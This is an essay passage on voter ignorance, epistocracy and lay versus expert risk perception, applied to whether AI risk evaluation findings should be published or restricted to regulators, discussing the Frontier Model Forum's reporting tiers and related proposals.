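Widespread ignorance would do limited harm if voters' mistakes cancelled out. If ten of 100 voters know which of two options is right and vote for it, while the other 90 know nothing and split evenly, the right option wins by 55 to 45. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation. An even split is only the average result of guessing, however. If the 90 tossed coins, the wrong option would win a majority about one time in eight. In an electorate of a million with the same proportions, this would practically never happen.

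Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, accepted this arithmetic but denied that voters guess at random. If 60 per cent of the 90 uninformed voters favour the wrong option, it wins by 54 votes to 46, even though all ten informed voters oppose it. The right option wins only if less than about 55.6 per cent of the uninformed voters favour the wrong one. In general, if a share *i* of the electorate is informed, this limit is 1/(2(1 − *i*)). In Caplan's own illustration of the miracle, one voter in a hundred is informed, which puts the limit at about 50.5 per cent, so a very slight shared bias would be enough to defeat the informed minority.

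To show that such biases exist, Caplan used the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, which *The Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University ran in 1996. Interviewers put the same questions to 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates. One question was whether a recent rise in petrol prices had more to do with supply and demand or with oil companies trying to increase their profits. Economists tended to blame supply and demand, while the public tended to blame the companies. Caplan objected that the public's answer cannot explain why petrol prices ever fall.

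Self-interest explained less than 20 per cent of the gap between economists and the public, even though economists are richer than average and have safer jobs. Allowing for ideology made the gap slightly wider. To test for these biases, Caplan used the survey's data on income, job security, race, sex, party and ideology to estimate what an otherwise average person with a doctorate in economics would believe. Education shifted answers in the same direction as economic training on 19 of the 37 questions, and in the opposite direction on only two.

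Caplan's calculation weakens two explanations of why economists might be wrong, but it doesn't test their answers against events. Economists could still share errors from their training. The effect of education is also uncertain, because people who stay in education differ from those who leave. If schooling itself accounted for most of the apparent effect, Somin's surveys should have shown knowledge rising along with education. Those surveys measured knowledge of politics rather than economics, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but Somin's is a reason not to expect too much from instruction.

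Caplan attributes the persistence of shared errors to what he calls rational irrationality. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he reasons that a false belief may comfort a voter and does him almost no harm at the ballot box, because his vote will hardly affect policy. Caplan recommends leaving more decisions to markets, where people bear the consequences of their own mistakes, rather than having experts rule. Somin (2004), in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, similarly prefers "foot voting", in which people choose a government by moving to where it governs. Someone deciding where to live controls the outcome, so she has more reason to inform herself.

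### A right to competent voters

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, begins with criminal juries. He imagines three that convict a defendant: one ignores the trial, one believes bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts him for being a Muslim. A government that knowingly enforced such a verdict would act unjustly, even if the defendant was guilty. Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, when those who decide are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. A jury's good record in other cases does not excuse a careless verdict.

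Elections also impose serious decisions on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan applies the principle to voters. He claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling others, much as it disqualifies them from performing surgery, and not that knowing more entitles anyone to rule. He believes that this avoids Estlund's complaint about inferring authority from knowledge.

Brennan's main proposal is an exam on basic social science and the candidates, which anyone could take regardless of age. His 2016 book, *Against Democracy*, also considers other systems. *Finding the Epistocrats* lists Mill's system of extra votes among them. In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan defends a version that would extend the vote as widely as possible and weight each vote by the voter's competence. Brennan also discusses a council of very knowledgeable citizens that could veto harmful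 laws.

Brennan grants for the sake of argument that a voter exam would be unjust, because reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line. He thinks it would be about as unjust as voting-age laws, which shut out some capable teenagers. He argues that universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. The jury comparison is weaker than he suggests. The jurors in his example admit after the trial how they reached their verdict, but after a real election nobody can show that a particular majority voted carelessly. Brennan can point only to general evidence that many voters are ill informed.

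### Would the chosen voters decide better?

Estlund's demographic objection is that the people who would pass such an exam may share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* notes that in surveys of political knowledge, Black and Hispanic Americans score lower than non-Hispanic white Americans, and women score lower than men, partly because they have less access to schools and workplaces where people acquire such knowledge. An electorate chosen by exam might therefore overlook harms that fall mainly on the people it excludes. An exam about AI would raise a similar worry, because many of those best able to pass it earn their living from the industry.

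Brennan replies that unequal results would reflect an earlier injustice without being unjust themselves. Requiring surgeons to have medical degrees is not unfair merely because some groups have had less chance to attend medical school. But voters influence education policy, whereas surgeons do not control who gets into school. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that people who owed their power to unequal schooling would gain a reason to leave it unequal, and could do so by doing nothing. Voting-age laws have no such effect, since children grow up whatever adults decide.

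The demographic objection also counts against some democratic reforms. A reformer might want to give young people extra votes because they have the largest stake in the distant future. But young voters may also share failings, such as inexperience, that outweigh this advantage, and nobody can tell beforehand which effect would be greater. Estlund accepts this implication and does not think that comparing people's judgement can justify either equal or unequal votes. His objection gives reformers of every kind a reason for caution, but it does not show that universal suffrage produces good decisions. The argument that equal votes are fair does not depend on comparing people's judgement.

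Experimental evidence also suggests that people can be knowledgeable about politics without having good judgement. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, discusses work by the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber, who gave people a 17-question test of general political knowledge and divided them at the median score. The more knowledgeable half more often sought out arguments for their existing views, and they spent more time and effort attacking opposing arguments. An epistocracy might therefore give more power to people who know more but are less willing to change their minds.

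Gibbons, who defends epistocracy, replies that scoring above the median on a short quiz does not make someone an expert. One Italian study measured political knowledge with only three questions. The experiments may count against an easy voter exam, but they are weak evidence about the much more knowledgeable members of a veto council. He concedes that nobody has shown these people to be more fair-minded either. He also points out that people who already cared about politics may both learn more and argue harder, so knowledge may not be the cause of the harder arguing. In the Lodge and Taber experiments, the least knowledgeable and middle thirds of participants held views about as extreme as those of the most knowledgeable third.

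Gunn (2019), in *Against Epistocracy*, doubts that experts know enough. He argues that Brennan never explains why they would avoid mistakes as damaging as those of ordinary voters, given how often social scientists disagree. An essay from the Niskanen Center argues that if specialists disagree about a policy, those on at least one side must lack the knowledge they need. This shows that experts can be wrong, but even if they often are, they may still be right more often than everyone else. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats*, a review of Brennan's book, adds that he never specifies which sources and evidence a competent citizen should trust. An exam limited to undisputed facts would avoid this problem, but it would not identify people who are good at resolving disputes.

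Somin shares many of Brennan's worries about voters but thinks his solution faces a similar problem. *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy* (Somin, 2019) suggests that the biggest weakness of epistocracy may be that "we lack the knowledge necessary to make it work well". Somebody has to decide what the exam covers, and Brennan admits that a governing party might use the exam to exclude its opponents. He also admits that he does not know whether epistocracy would produce better policy than universal suffrage, and proposes that a single US state with little corruption, such as New Hampshire, try it first.

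### From votes to disclosure

Epistocracy allocates votes, not information, and an epistocrat has good reasons to want AI risk findings published. Brennan expects companies would sell courses to people preparing for his voter exam. If the exam had questions about the dangers of AI, people could prepare for them only by reading what evaluators had found. The ignorant jury in his example is to blame because it ignored the evidence presented in court. If the judge had kept that evidence from the jurors, they would have been just as ignorant and the defendant no better off. By the same reasoning, withholding AI risk findings from people who still vote would worsen the injustice Brennan describes.

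An epistocrat might prefer to move AI policy from voters to a specialist agency. Independent central banks already work roughly this way, since experts set interest rates without asking voters or legislators. Yet the US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its rate-setting meetings. Brennan's competence principle applies to officials too, so somebody outside an AI regulator would need to see the evidence behind its decisions. But auditors or courts with confidential access might be enough, so the principle does not strictly require publication.

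The technocrat can argue from voters' ignorance to restricted disclosure only by also assuming that published findings will go unread or be misread. The example of the 100 voters shows that unread findings would have very different effects from misread ones. Suppose again that ten voters are informed and that 60 per cent of the other 90 lean the wrong way.

| After publication | Informed voters | Uninformed voters who lean the wrong way | Right option v. wrong option |
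|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the finding | 10 | 60% of 90 | 46–54 |
| Ten more voters read and understand it | 20 | 60% of 80 | 52–48 |
| Ten more understand it, but headlines mislead many others | 20 | 70% of 80 | 44–56 |

The result does not change if nobody reads the finding, and the right option wins if ten more voters understand it. Publication makes the result worse than before only if it misleads enough of the others to outweigh what the ten have learned, which would require the lean towards the wrong option among the remaining 80 to rise above 67.5 per cent. If nobody learned anything, however, even a small increase in error would do harm.

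Research on political ignorance gives good reason to expect that most voters will not read AI risk findings. They have little incentive to, and decades of rising education levels do not seem to have made them much better informed about politics. But this reasoning applies to people as voters. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child, or a hospital buying diagnostic software, makes a choice that determines the outcome, as Somin's foot voters do. His theory implies that they have more reason than voters to look for information about the product's dangers, or to ask someone who has read it. It gives less reason to expect people to inform themselves about dangers that nobody can avoid by choosing another product, such as an attacker using a model to design a weapon.

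The evidence that people would misread the findings is weaker. Somin argues that rational ignorance leads people to use information poorly as well as to acquire too little of it, and Lodge and Taber's experiments show one form this poor use takes. Caplan found that the public thinks economic conditions are worse than they are and distrusts profit-seeking companies. People with those habits might take a developer's frank report of a near miss as proof of recklessness. But surveys of what people already believe cannot show that reading a finding makes their beliefs less accurate. If anything, Caplan's evidence suggests that people who learn more move closer to the experts. Whether lay people misjudge physical dangers is a separate question with its own research.

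To support secrecy, the technocrat would have to show that people who read a finding judged worse than similar people who did not. The surveys of voter ignorance and economic beliefs do not make that comparison. People who never see a finding will still form opinions about AI and vote on them, perhaps relying on rumours or AI companies' advertising. Somin warned in 2004 that elites may manipulate voters who know too little, and a company that shares its findings only with a regulator has more opportunity to manipulate them.

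## Expert risk regulation and the argument from misjudged danger

Unlike surveys of political ignorance, which measure what people have not learned, research on risk also covers people who have heard about a danger and may be reacting to it badly. In 1990, science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared how the public and experts viewed various risks. The public gave a high priority to industrial pollution of waterways and little thought to radon, an invisible radioactive gas that can build up in houses. The experts ranked radon above the pollution.

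Stephen Breyer, an appeals court judge who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, thought that mistakes like this were distorting American law. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1995), first published in 1993, he proposed an independent agency of risk experts with enough prestige and authority to correct them. Zubler (1994), in a review of the book, retells Breyer's story of a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. Spending an extra $9.3 million on cleanup raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat the site's dirt from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate dirt, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

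Breyer called this tunnel vision, because the regulators pursued one duty so zealously that they lost sight of the cost. He also thought publicity largely decided which risks agencies dealt with, and that agencies put very different values on a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. If enough other measures could save lives as cheaply as the cabin rule, $4.2 billion would save about 42,000 people.

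In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Stephen Breyer argued that when people overestimate a danger, Congress hurriedly passes strict laws. Scientists cannot say exactly how harmful a chemical is, so regulators have to rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. The public then loses confidence and demands still stricter rules. Breyer did not expect better explanations to break the circle, since he thought the normal human mind was bad at this kind of problem. He wanted civil servants to build careers across several agencies and then join a small central group, shielded from political pressure, that would set priorities. He hoped that success would earn the group public trust, as it had for the US military.

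At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer's book had already answered this criticism by arguing that a single group would replace many scattered decisions with a few large ones and publicise its criteria, so that Congress and the public could follow what the government was doing. His proposal therefore called for insulating experts from pressure but not for keeping evidence secret.

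Breyer was less supportive of warnings to consumers. He wrote that someone reading a drug label wants to know what to do, not how likely the drug is to cause harm. Zubler objects that people take medicines for different purposes and accept different risks, so one instruction will not suit them all. He also cites evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately. But workers can see what happens to their colleagues, so this evidence does not show that people can judge a hazard like radon equally well.

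### How alarm grows

In *The Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) gave a fuller account of why people misjudge danger and concluded that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. His account relied on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or recall examples of it.

Some of the best evidence that people misjudge danger comes from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). It describes studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They had a rough idea of which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide was about as common as death by stroke,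 which was 11 times more frequent. Two local newspapers had a similar bias, carrying about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The researchers cautioned that newspapers might be responding to their readers' concerns as well as shaping them.

Strong emotion can also lead people to ignore how unlikely a harm is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) supports this with experiments. When researchers vividly described the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause, people offered no more money to remove a risk ten times as large. Others asked for about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether it was certain or had a 1 per cent chance of happening.

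These individual errors can spread. Suppose a woman hears that chemicals have leaked under her street. She knows nothing about toxicology, but she signs a petition because three of her neighbours look worried. The next neighbour sees four worried people and takes this as stronger evidence, although only the first of the four had any evidence of a danger. A sceptic keeps quiet to avoid seeming callous, and television coverage then spreads the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call this an availability cascade. They accept that campaigners who start one sometimes do good. To limit the harm, they would better insulate civil servants from mass demands for new rules, and create an easily accessible scientific database so that people relied less on popular misperceptions. Their proposals do not support restricting disclosure, since the database would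 give the public more information about risk.

A technocrat could find better support in the early debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Leading scientists told the public about the remote possibility of new organisms escaping and causing contamination. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the public first praised the scientists for their responsibility, but then the scariest speculation got the most publicity, and people ended up vilifying them. The scientists soon regretted speaking out. This case shows that announcing a hypothetical danger can make it seem greater, and that those who announce it may suffer for their candour, but not that the resulting safeguards were worse than those scientists would have chosen in private.

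Availability can also make people too calm. Residents of flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and sales of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and fall as memories fade. Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that a vivid reminder of what can go wrong may lead people to take precautions they would otherwise neglect. If a serious danger has not yet caused a disaster, withholding the evidence would leave people complacent.

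### What people mean by risk

Some differences between the public and experts are not factual errors. *Rating the risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a social club and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, and club members ranked it eighth. Experts rated nuclear power much lower, but they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

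The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. Experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. Asked about a disastrous year, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in a given year. The figures are not quite comparable, because "prompt" leaves out people who would die of cancer years later.

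Participants also rated each item on nine qualities, including how voluntary, controllable and familiar the risk is. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. The nine ratings reduced to two broad factors, which psychologists usually call dread and unfamiliarity. *Rating the Risks* reports that League members' and students' own estimates of deaths, combined with their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, predicted their perceived risk almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' judgements of risk.

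Defenders of the public reply that fatality counts leave out things that people reasonably care about. One technology might kill 100 people every year, while another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Over 50 years, the first will kill 5,000 people, while the second has about a 5 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe and will otherwise kill nobody. Someone can understand this arithmetic and still fear the second technology more, or object to a risk because it falls on people who get none of the benefit or on future generations.

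This reply assumes that the qualities explain the fear, but the fear might come first and lead people to rate nuclear power badly on every quality. Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, disputes the common view that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do. However, all four groups in the 1979 study rated the nine qualities similarly. The experts agreed that people dread nuclear power and that it could cause a catastrophe, yet rated its risk low. Fear is unlikely to have produced the experts' ratings, so at least part of the dispute was about what the word "risk" should include.

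Reassurance can fail even when it is accurate. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains why each way that buried nuclear waste might leak is improbable, and an audience that responds by thinking they had not realised so many things could go wrong. The wording of a question also affects how people estimate risk. People who estimated how many of every 100,000 flu patients die gave an average answer of 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch flu in a normal year and estimated the total number of deaths. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Whoever writes the public summary of a risk can therefore change how dangerous it seems without saying anything false. Restricted disclosure would increase this power, because readers could not check the summary against the full finding.

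### Experts without statistics

Experts have an advantage when they can count deaths. *Facts vs. Fears* gives examples of what may happen when they have to rely on judgement instead. In one experiment, people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated what share of failures each accounted for. Lay people who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". When the researchers left out the starter, the ignition and mischief by other people, that share should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Professional mechanics did somewhat better. Their estimate rose from 6 to 21.5 per cent, when it should have reached 44.1.

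In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If their confidence had been justified and their errors independent, all seven would miss less than once in 100 trials. An official review committee was certain that the Reactor Safety Study also understated its margins of error.

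Regulators can make the same errors that Breyer found in the public. *Behavioral Public Choice*, a paper on the Brookings Institution's website, argues that agencies overestimate small risks and that the EPA treats hypothetical exposure as if it were real. The New Hampshire case, in which the children were not eating the dirt, is a fair example. Breyer would say that public pressure caused that error and that experts insulated from such pressure would avoid it. But nobody was pressuring the mechanics or the engineers, so insulation alone would not have corrected their errors.

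Slovic and colleagues concluded that excluding the public from decisions about risk would be misguided. They pointed out that safety depends on many lay people obeying rules, accepting substitutes and voting sensibly. In their view, exclusive control by experts would be more efficient in the short term but would hinder the longer work of creating an informed citizenry.

### Kahan's objection to Sunstein

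Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thought Sunstein had misunderstood what people do when they disagree about risk. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Balkinization, 2005), he called Sunstein's theory the "irrational weigher" model because it treats people as bad at weighing costs and benefits. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues proposed instead that people judge dangers partly through their cultural values, which they called cultural cognition. For example, people who value individual freedom and established hierarchies tend to worry less about industrial pollution than people who value equality and community.

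On this account, a dispute over guns is partly about what kind of society the law should endorse. An expert's cost-benefit analysis leaves that question out. Kahan and his co-authors acknowledge that this may be the best thing about such analysis, since it lets officials make a rule without endorsing one side's way of life.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality, not an alternative to it, because much of the difference between cultures comes from people copying those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, replied that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions. Both are partly right. If a man ignores radon because none of his friends mention it, officials can correct his mistake without overriding any value he holds. If he objects to living beside a waste dump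 that enriches people elsewhere, correcting his estimate of the danger will not address his objection. Surveys that measure only how risky people think something is cannot distinguish these cases.

### The motivated-numeracy experiment

If people misjudge risk because they reason poorly, those who reason well about numbers should disagree less. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers, then gave each person a table of results from a fictional study. Some tables showed whether a skin cream helped a rash. Others used the same numbers to show whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

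The table was designed so that the most obvious comparisons gave the wrong answer. In a similar table with invented round numbers, 225 patients who used the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 105 patients who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream appears to work if a reader compares 225 with 75, or 225 with 105. But only 75 per cent of the patients who used it improved, against 84 per cent of those who did not, so the users did worse. The experimenters reversed the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

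Across all versions of the problem, 59 per cent of people answered wrongly. In the skin cream version, the most numerate tenth were right 75 per cent of the time, and party made no meaningful difference. In the gun ban version, only 57 per cent of this group were right, and their answers depended heavily on which side the data favoured. The researchers then estimated how much more likely a highly numerate person was to answer correctly than a less numerate person with the same politics.

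| Politics | Advantage when the data supported their side | Advantage when the data opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (±20) | 11 points (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (±16) | 3 points (±16) |

Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to be right if the data supported their side than if it opposed it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that highly numerate people accepted the quick, wrong answer when they liked it and did the harder calculation when they did not. The table shows that numeracy widened the gap because it helped people much more with welcome data than with unwelcome data. This rules out the more extreme conclusion, sometimes drawn, that numeracy made people worse at reading unwelcome data.

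The 20-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of 16 points, so it needed replication. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, again found that people read political data in a biased way, but did not find that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected, in emails that appeared on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), that their study differed from his in its number of participants and in how much they varied in numeracy and ideology. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, also questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. The objection is reasonable, since a small and uniform sample can easily miss a difference between subgroups, but it does not confirm the original result. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, still describe the earlier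 research as divided on how ideology and cognitive skill interact. The evidence that people misread data along partisan lines is therefore stronger than the evidence that cognitive skill makes them do it more.

Even the weaker result is awkward for technocrats, who want to give findings to people who are good with evidence. In this experiment such people still misread evidence that went against their politics, so a test of technical ability would not be enough to select impartial readers. The experiment does not show that a regulator's staff would make the same mistake, because the participants were not professional risk assessors, who may have better habits and a reputation to protect.

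The result is no less a problem for democrats who hope that education and clear information will produce agreement. Kahan and colleagues think that partisan misreading makes sense for the individual, because one person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but the wrong opinion can make her friends stop trusting her. Caplan's voters keep false beliefs that are comforting and do them little harm individually, while the people Kahan describes keep theirs to avoid losing their friends' trust, so better science lessons would not give either group much reason to change.

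Kahan and colleagues do not recommend Breyer's remedy. They stress that very few facts become badges of political identity; Americans of all parties agree about antibiotics, for example. When a fact has not become a badge, ordinary people usually reach sound conclusions by working out whom to trust. The task is therefore to keep facts from becoming badges, though the experiment did not test any way of doing this.

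The experiment also did not compare people who read a finding with similar people who did not, which is the comparison needed to argue for secrecy. Participants were asked only which result a table supported, not whether they favoured a gun ban before and after reading it.

### Carrying the lessons over to AI

The clearest evidence that the public misjudges risk came from people's estimates of how many people die from various causes, which researchers could check against known figures. No such figures exist for how many people advanced AI will kill. Nuclear power in 1980 is a closer comparison, because serious accidents were so rare that experts had to estimate their probability from models and judgement. Slovic and colleagues concluded that neither supporters nor opponents of nuclear power clearly had the more accurate view, since vivid images could exaggerate the public's fears and experts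 could overlook ways for a reactor to fail. Without accident statistics, a gap between lay and expert opinion on AI is likewise not evidence that the public is wrong. Assessing how well each group judges AI risk requires separate evidence from surveys and forecasts.

Breyer's proposal also assumes that his experts will broadly agree. An official ranking radon against water pollution can consult measurements of exposure and disease. But if specialists disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever chooses the members of the insulated body will largely determine its conclusions. Shielding that body from politics would then protect the appointer's opinion from challenge. A government could reduce this problem by appointing people who disagree, but they might not agree on the single ranking Breyer wanted.

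The car diagram study may be the most useful of these for anyone who writes or reads an AI risk finding. Readers of a report that covers five dangerous abilities can easily overlook a sixth, and the mechanics' answers suggest that specialists would overlook it too. The report's writers can reduce this error by listing what they did not test and by letting more people read the report, since an outsider with different experience may notice what is missing.

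Cascades are a more serious worry for AI than the statistical errors are. News of an alarming incident could spread long before anyone knew how likely it was to recur, and a legislature might respond with a rule that addressed the wrong danger. Kuran and Sunstein's remedy would be to slow down rule-making and make reliable evidence easier to find. Secrecy would do neither. A cascade can still start from a leak or a rumour, and officials who had withheld the evidence would then have to ask a frightened public to take their word.

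## The case for giving AI risk findings only to regulators and evaluators

People who now argue for restricted disclosure of AI risk findings worry that a public report would also reach readers such as attackers and rival companies. They add that developers admit more in private, and that officials can act on a finding when most readers cannot. They seldom argue that citizens would panic. Nearly all of them would still publish something, so they differ from their critics mainly over how much the public should see and who should decide.

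### Readers who would misuse a finding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) clearly states the security argument. The Forum is an industry body of advanced AI developers, and its guidelines cover tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum warns that publishing the results may create both information hazards and attention hazards.

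An attention hazard arises when publicity draws readers' attention to a danger they could already have discovered but had not thought about. Unlike an information hazard, it need not reveal anything new. Suppose an evaluator reports that one chatbot has weak safeguards and is unusually good at answering dangerous questions about biology. The report contains no biology, but a would-be attacker can learn from it which product to try.

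The attention hazard is a reason to doubt that a lack of expertise keeps the public from misusing a finding. Although most people could not follow a laboratory method, anyone could act on a tip to use one chatbot instead of another. Redacting the technical passages would not help, because the conclusion itself is dangerous.

### Three tiers for biological tests

The Forum sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers. An asterisk marks an item that may change tier depending on the results.

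| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | The research question, an outline of the methods, the participants' expertise, the names of the models*, sample tasks*, main findings* and limitations |
| 2 | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full accounts of how an attack might happen*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results* and techniques for getting more out of a model* |
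| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the danger, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model*, training data and private test sets |

The Forum wants the first tier to be public so that people have reason to trust the results and other scientists can repeat or compare the studies. The second tier lets experts argue in detail about how an attack might happen, although the Forum would mostly withhold the worst scenarios even from them. Information about a specific weakness goes only to people who need it to make a decision.

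Under the Forum's general rule, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. For example, many experts thought developers should publish their techniques for drawing out more of a model's abilities, but the Forum did not find enough agreement and left the techniques in the second tier. A finding will therefore stay restricted when experts cannot agree, even if most of them favour releasing it.

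The Forum is less certain about naming models. It says a report should leave out a model's name if the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It also says evaluators should name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. Naming a model attracts both attackers and defenders, and the Forum does not settle which matters more when a publicly available model has a serious weakness.

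Selectively withholding model names can also alert attackers. If a developer's reports normally name the model and one does not, an attentive attacker can guess that its findings are dangerous. The developer could hide this signal only by leaving the name out of some harmless reports too.

A subtler problem is that the public may see more detail about reassuring findings than about alarming ones. Some experts argue for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the details to check the claim. But when a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations and two go badly. The public could then read eight detailed, reassuring studies and two brief ratings. All of them would be accurate, but a reader who judged by the weight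 of published evidence would underestimate the risk.

Even so, the Forum would tell the public that a model had reached a high level of risk. Its guidelines support withholding only details and, occasionally, the model's name.

It also limits secrecy by allowing information about a specific weakness to go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Security researchers have long treated software flaws in much the same way. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors similarly include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Without a deadline, a company could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. A delay also makes sense only for problems that a developer can repair, so it would not apply to a finding that managers ignored the company's own safety rules.

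### Reporting to people who can act

Kolt and colleagues put more weight on the needs of government. New systems have caught regulators unprepared before. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, did not cover foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Kolt and colleagues therefore call for regulators to have access to AI comparable to that of aviation regulators, who inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, who have inside access to new products.

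Its scheme divides reports by subject. Information about development and deployment, such as training data, computing hardware and planned training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. This second group includes test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities, and failures of a company's safety procedures.

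Officials would use the reports to design rules and order further tests. Developers would learn from one another's failures. Only developers that contribute reports would receive any, which gives them a reason to take part. Independent experts would use the reports to advise governments on subjects where officials lack knowledge.

"Sensitive" means different things in this scheme and in the Forum's tiers. The Forum's most restricted tier is largely for knowledge that an attacker could exploit, while Kolt and colleagues reserve theirs for commercial secrets. Under their scheme, a list of training hardware would go only to government. Evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would also go to rival companies and outside experts, although the developer could limit which agencies saw it. Both choices may be sensible, but a citizen who hears that a passage is too sensitive to publish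 cannot tell whether its release would endanger her or only cost the company money.

The two kinds of secret also overlap. Kolt and colleagues give the example of alignment techniques, methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. Such a technique makes the model both safer and a better product, so it is unclear how the scheme should classify it.

The argument that governments should receive findings because they have the power to act assumes that they are able to use that power. The paper calls for agencies with secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and it concedes that this combination is a "new 'muscle'" that governments will have to develop. When the paper was written, an executive order from President Biden required some developers to report to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A published report remains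 available to the next government and to everyone else, even if a change of administration closes the confidential channel.

### What confidentiality does for candour

A developer that had to publish every near miss might become reluctant to look for them. Kolt and colleagues note that reports could damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some companies from testing rigorously. They suggest removing the company's name from reports before rivals and outside experts see them, while giving trusted government agencies the full version. They also suggest safe harbours, rules that protect a company from liability arising from its own reports.

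These measures address a real incentive, but anonymity would be hard to maintain. The paper itself warns that readers may infer which company wrote a report from the tests it describes. With so few companies at the frontier, this would happen often.

A confidential channel also can't give regulators evidence that a company never collected. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four ways companies can obstruct knowledge of a risk. Companies can influence which studies take place, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust them, and avoid acknowledging the danger. A confidential channel addresses only the control over who sees the results, and only for results the company passes on. If the company has not run a test that might reveal a danger, the regulator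 can receive all of its results and still not learn of the risk.

The proposed remedies include requiring companies to carry out certain experiments, moving risk assessments outside the company and protecting people who report risks. They also include both weaker protection for confidential information and stronger legal privileges. These two options would have opposite effects, because a legal privilege can keep some communications out of court. The candour argument still supports some protection from lawsuits, which may help a company investigate honestly, but it doesn't justify hiding the findings from everyone except officials.

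### How the law divides findings

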